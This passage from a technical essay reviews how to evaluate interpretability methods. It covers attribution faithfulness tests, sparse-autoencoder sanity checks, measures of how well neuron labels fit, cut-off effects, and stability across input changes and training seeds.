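The team should also check whether the loss comes from how the codes group words or from the vector that represents each code. That vector is typically an average of many words' vectors, and the network may respond oddly to an average it has never encountered. The team can test this by swapping in the vector of a real word with the same code, such as "flimsy" for "thin". If this preserves, say, 92% of predictions, the grouping is sound and the averaging caused the loss, but if it preserves only 63%, the code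 groups words that the model treats differently.

### Is the attribution right?

The most direct way to test an attribution method is on a network whose workings are known. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of such a network by hand. It has 17 layers, counts the pixels of each colour in an image and identifies the most common colour among the coloured patches. Training a network on artificial images would not have been enough, because a trained network can ignore some of the relevant objects. In one of their experiments, the relevant objects were in the centre and at the edge of the image, and a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. A correct attribution would have looked wrong to anyone who assumed the network used both.

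To pass Zhang and colleagues' test, a method's attributions had to match the pixels that the hand-built network used with an F1 score of at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the baseline was black. LIME passed with regions from the segmentation program SAM but failed with those from an older program. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. These tests can expose a bad method or setting, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a trained network.

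With a trained language model, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* does this for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 7 into 32,768 features. The researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features. Three attribution methods then scored how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. Finally, the researchers changed the activation of each of 116 features and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

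For a small neural probe, the scores had the following correlations with the measured effects:

| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the values 0.279 and 0.278 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Yet the three methods' feature rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The methods explained the same probe and used the same background data, so they could easily share errors. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them describes the model accurately.

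The poor results for direction may come partly from how the researchers averaged the scores. For their linear probe, the average SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation in 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly arbitrary. The plain weights $w_j$, without this difference, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual sentences also matched the direction better than averaged scores did.

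The experiment also compares two different systems, because the attributions explain a probe's output while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. A score can be right about the probe and still fail the test if GPT-2's later layers don't use what the probe uses. The same difference limits VQLC's removal test, in which Yu and colleagues measured a probe's accuracy.

The researchers also edited sentences in known ways to test whether the attributions identified the features whose activations had changed. When they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated changed from unchanged features with an AUC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520. The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Attributions may therefore be much less useful for identifying missing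 evidence than for identifying evidence that is present.

### Are the units better than random ones?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right units. They made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

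For real activations, they trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B and restricted some of them. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They compared these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
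| Accuracy of predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact while leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features. With 73,728 features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. A fair control for the unit step should use as many random units as the real dictionary has entries, because the best of 73,728 random directions is much harder to beat than the best of ten.

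The restricted version is only partly random, however, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change during training. With fixed random directions, the share of variance reproduced fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Training does improve the units, but good results on the usual scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

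### Does the label fit?

People often check a label by looking at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the label applies. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why this isn't enough. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Share of active inputs that fit the label | Share of inputs fitting the label that are active | Overlap |
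|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a feature is active on pets, checking only its active inputs can't show that the label "animal" is too broad, and checking only the inputs that fit the label can't show that "dog" is too narrow. Overlap (intersection over union) penalises both mistakes. It is the number of inputs that are both active and fit the label, divided by the number that are active, fit the label, or both.

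Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the inputs that fit a correct label, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until twice as many fit, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. One measure that failed was the share of active inputs that fit the label, which never fell in the extra labels test.

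Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a label fits a unit, because most units are rarely active. If a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and its label fits those 10 and 10 others, predicting activity from the label is right 99.9% of the time, although the label is twice as broad as it should be. The overlap between the inputs that fit the label and those that activate the unit is only 0.5.

Most of these measures require a cut-off above which the unit counts as active, and the choice of cut-off can determine which label fits best. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.9 for dogs, 0.5 for cats and 0 for everything else. The best label is "dog" with a cut-off of 0.7 and "pet" with a cut-off of 0.3. Neither label shows that the neuron responds more strongly to dogs than to cats.

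Correlation and cosine similarity avoid this cut-off by using the activation values themselves. For units whose function was known, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.877 out of 1, while overlap and F1 both scored 0.814. The researchers suggest that making activations binary discards useful information and that no single cut-off suits every neuron. But even correlation failed the extra labels test when half the sample consisted of the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, as in some published evaluations. The sample should therefore reflect how often the unit is active. It also shouldn't include inputs used to write the label.

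### How evaluation settings change the ranking

Cut-offs can also change which attribution method appears best. In a made-up image of ten pixels, two pixels contain the relevant shape. Method A gives each of them a score of 0.30 and each of the other eight 0.05. Method B gives one shape pixel 0.90, one background pixel 0.10, and the rest zero. Method B looks better on the full scores, with 90% of its total inside the shape compared with 60% for A. But if we keep only each method's top two pixels, A looks better, because both of its pixels are inside the shape and only one of B's is.

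Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, compared full ("soft") maps with maps cut to their top 10% on artificial shapes and medical scans. They combined four measures of how well each map matched the relevant region. When that region was the object's full area, the best of four attribution methods was as follows:

| Images | Best with full maps | Best with the top 10% |
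|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Solid shapes | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest scans | Plain gradients | Plain gradients |

On the solid shapes, Integrated Gradients fell from first to third, although neither the network nor the original attributions had changed. Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed version of Grad-CAM, likewise lost its lead on the brain scans.

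Karagoz and colleagues also represented the correct answer in four ways, as the full area, its outline, a box around it or a single point. For each attribution method, they ranked the four representations by how well the maps matched them, then compared the rankings from full maps with those from cut maps. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The average was 0.67 for flat shapes, 0.42 for both solid shapes and brain scans, and −0.17 for chest scans.

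The exact cut-off most affects measures of the distance between the map and the object, and moderately affects measures of overlap. It doesn't affect whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. Comparisons should therefore include results for several cut-offs. Even if those results agree, they measure the map's plausibility, not its fidelity to the model.

### Comparing explanations with different units

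Pixel-removal scores are even harder to interpret when the explanations use different units. Suppose a network recognises an image by a faint stripe pattern that covers all of it. Removing the pattern means subtracting one unit if the units are waves, but removing nearly every unit if they are pixels. Both explanations may be correct, but the wave explanation looks far better if the horizontal axis of the test shows the share of units removed. It looks poor if the axis shows the share of pixels changed, because subtracting one wave changes the whole image.

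Removal can also create unfamiliar inputs, such as a hard edge around a covered patch or ripples after subtracting a wave. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar inputs by building two versions of their network, one that ignored unfamiliar colours and one that responded to them unpredictably. They then compared how three tests ranked attribution methods with the ranking based on the pixels that the network really used:

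| Test | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unpredictable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes groups of pixels and checks whether their summed attribution scores match the change in the model's output. When the model's responses were unpredictable, the insertion test's ranking was unrelated to the true ranking. Testing explanations that use different units creates different unfamiliar inputs, so the tests can distort each explanation's score by a different amount.

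Schnake and colleagues argue that testing explanations by pixel removal or by overlap with a marked box assumes that the explanations share the same coordinates. They therefore compared methods by how well each supports a task. DictXAI's retraining test, for example, uses each method to help remove a watermark from the training images, then measures the accuracy of a new network trained on them. This accuracy can be compared across methods, whether they remove pixels, waves or atoms. Other tasks could be finding which of two models relies on a shortcut, or predicting the inputs on which a model will fail.

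But a task can favour one kind of unit too. Schnake and colleagues left TCAV and CRP out of the watermark comparison because neither can directly remove an internal concept from an input image. A task that required switching off part of the network might instead have excluded DictXAI. Task-based tests are therefore best for choosing a method for the specific task they test.

### Stability under small changes

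A change to the input that barely affects the model should barely affect the explanation. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested this for two systems that report lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. One marks regions with MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, and the other asks a vision-language model about the image.

The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out different combinations of them. Their measure of faithfulness was the correlation between covering the regions relevant to a concept and the change in the system's response. For stability, they added a date or a hospital logo and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after, with 1 for identical regions. The vision-language system had these results on ten images from the APTOS collection:

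| Concept | Faithfulness | Overlap after adding a date | Overlap after adding a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Optic disc | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The lesion explanations were the most stable and the least faithful. An explanation that ignored the image would be perfectly stable, so stability is a merit only if the explanation also passes a test of faithfulness. In this system, only the vessel explanations had statistically significant faithfulness, and the result held in all four image collections, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.71. With MedSAM, lesions scored higher than vessels on the APTOS images (0.54 versus 0.13). One average score per system would hide these differences.

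The study used only 40 images, and its overlap scores are coarse. If two explanations each highlight five of the seven regions and differ in one, their overlap is only 4/6, or 0.67. Mollapour and colleagues tested how the systems detect the three concepts, not how a diagnostic model uses them. A vessel explanation could pass every test here even if a separate model for diagnosing eye disease did not use the vessels.

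For DictXAI, Schnake and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the output's sensitivity to an atom can change. Let $s_j(x)$ be the rate at which the model's output changes with the weight of atom $d_j$. If the model's gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, then

$$|s_j(x_1)-s_j(x_2)|\le L\,\|d_j\|\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

A small change in the input therefore changes this sensitivity only slightly. But the condition fails for ordinary ReLU networks where a unit switches on or off, because the gradient jumps there. The bound also doesn't prevent sparse coding from choosing different atoms after a small change, much as a vector near the boundary between two codes can switch from one to the other.

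### Stability across training seeds

Programs use random numbers to set starting weights, order the training data and sample combinations of features. A seed fixes these numbers, so repeating the work with several seeds shows which findings depend on chance. An auditor should change one source of randomness at a time:

| What to repeat | What stays fixed | What a different result can mean |
|---|---|---|
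| The attribution | The model and the units | The method used too few samples |
| The codebook, clusters or autoencoder | The model | The units are partly an accident of fitting |
| The model's training | The data and the explanation method | The models may really work differently |

The GPT-2 experiment shows how easily a seed can change the result. The linear probe's roughly 1,400 nonzero weights helped determine which 116 features the researchers studied. Without a fixed seed, refitting the probe changed which weights were zero, and therefore which features were on the list. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but doesn't show that another seed would give a similar one. When the researchers tested samples of only 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they combined the results from several seeds and corrected for multiple tests.

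Comparing two codebooks requires matching their entries first, because entry 12 in one may correspond to entry 305 in the other. An auditor can run the same new texts through both and pair the entries that cover the most similar sets of words. Shuffling one codebook's assignments shows how much overlap to expect by chance. If 300 of 400 entries have a close match in every run, those 300 are reasonable candidates for a shared vocabulary. The other 100 may still predict the model's behaviour, but anyone who names them in a report should state that they depend on the seed.
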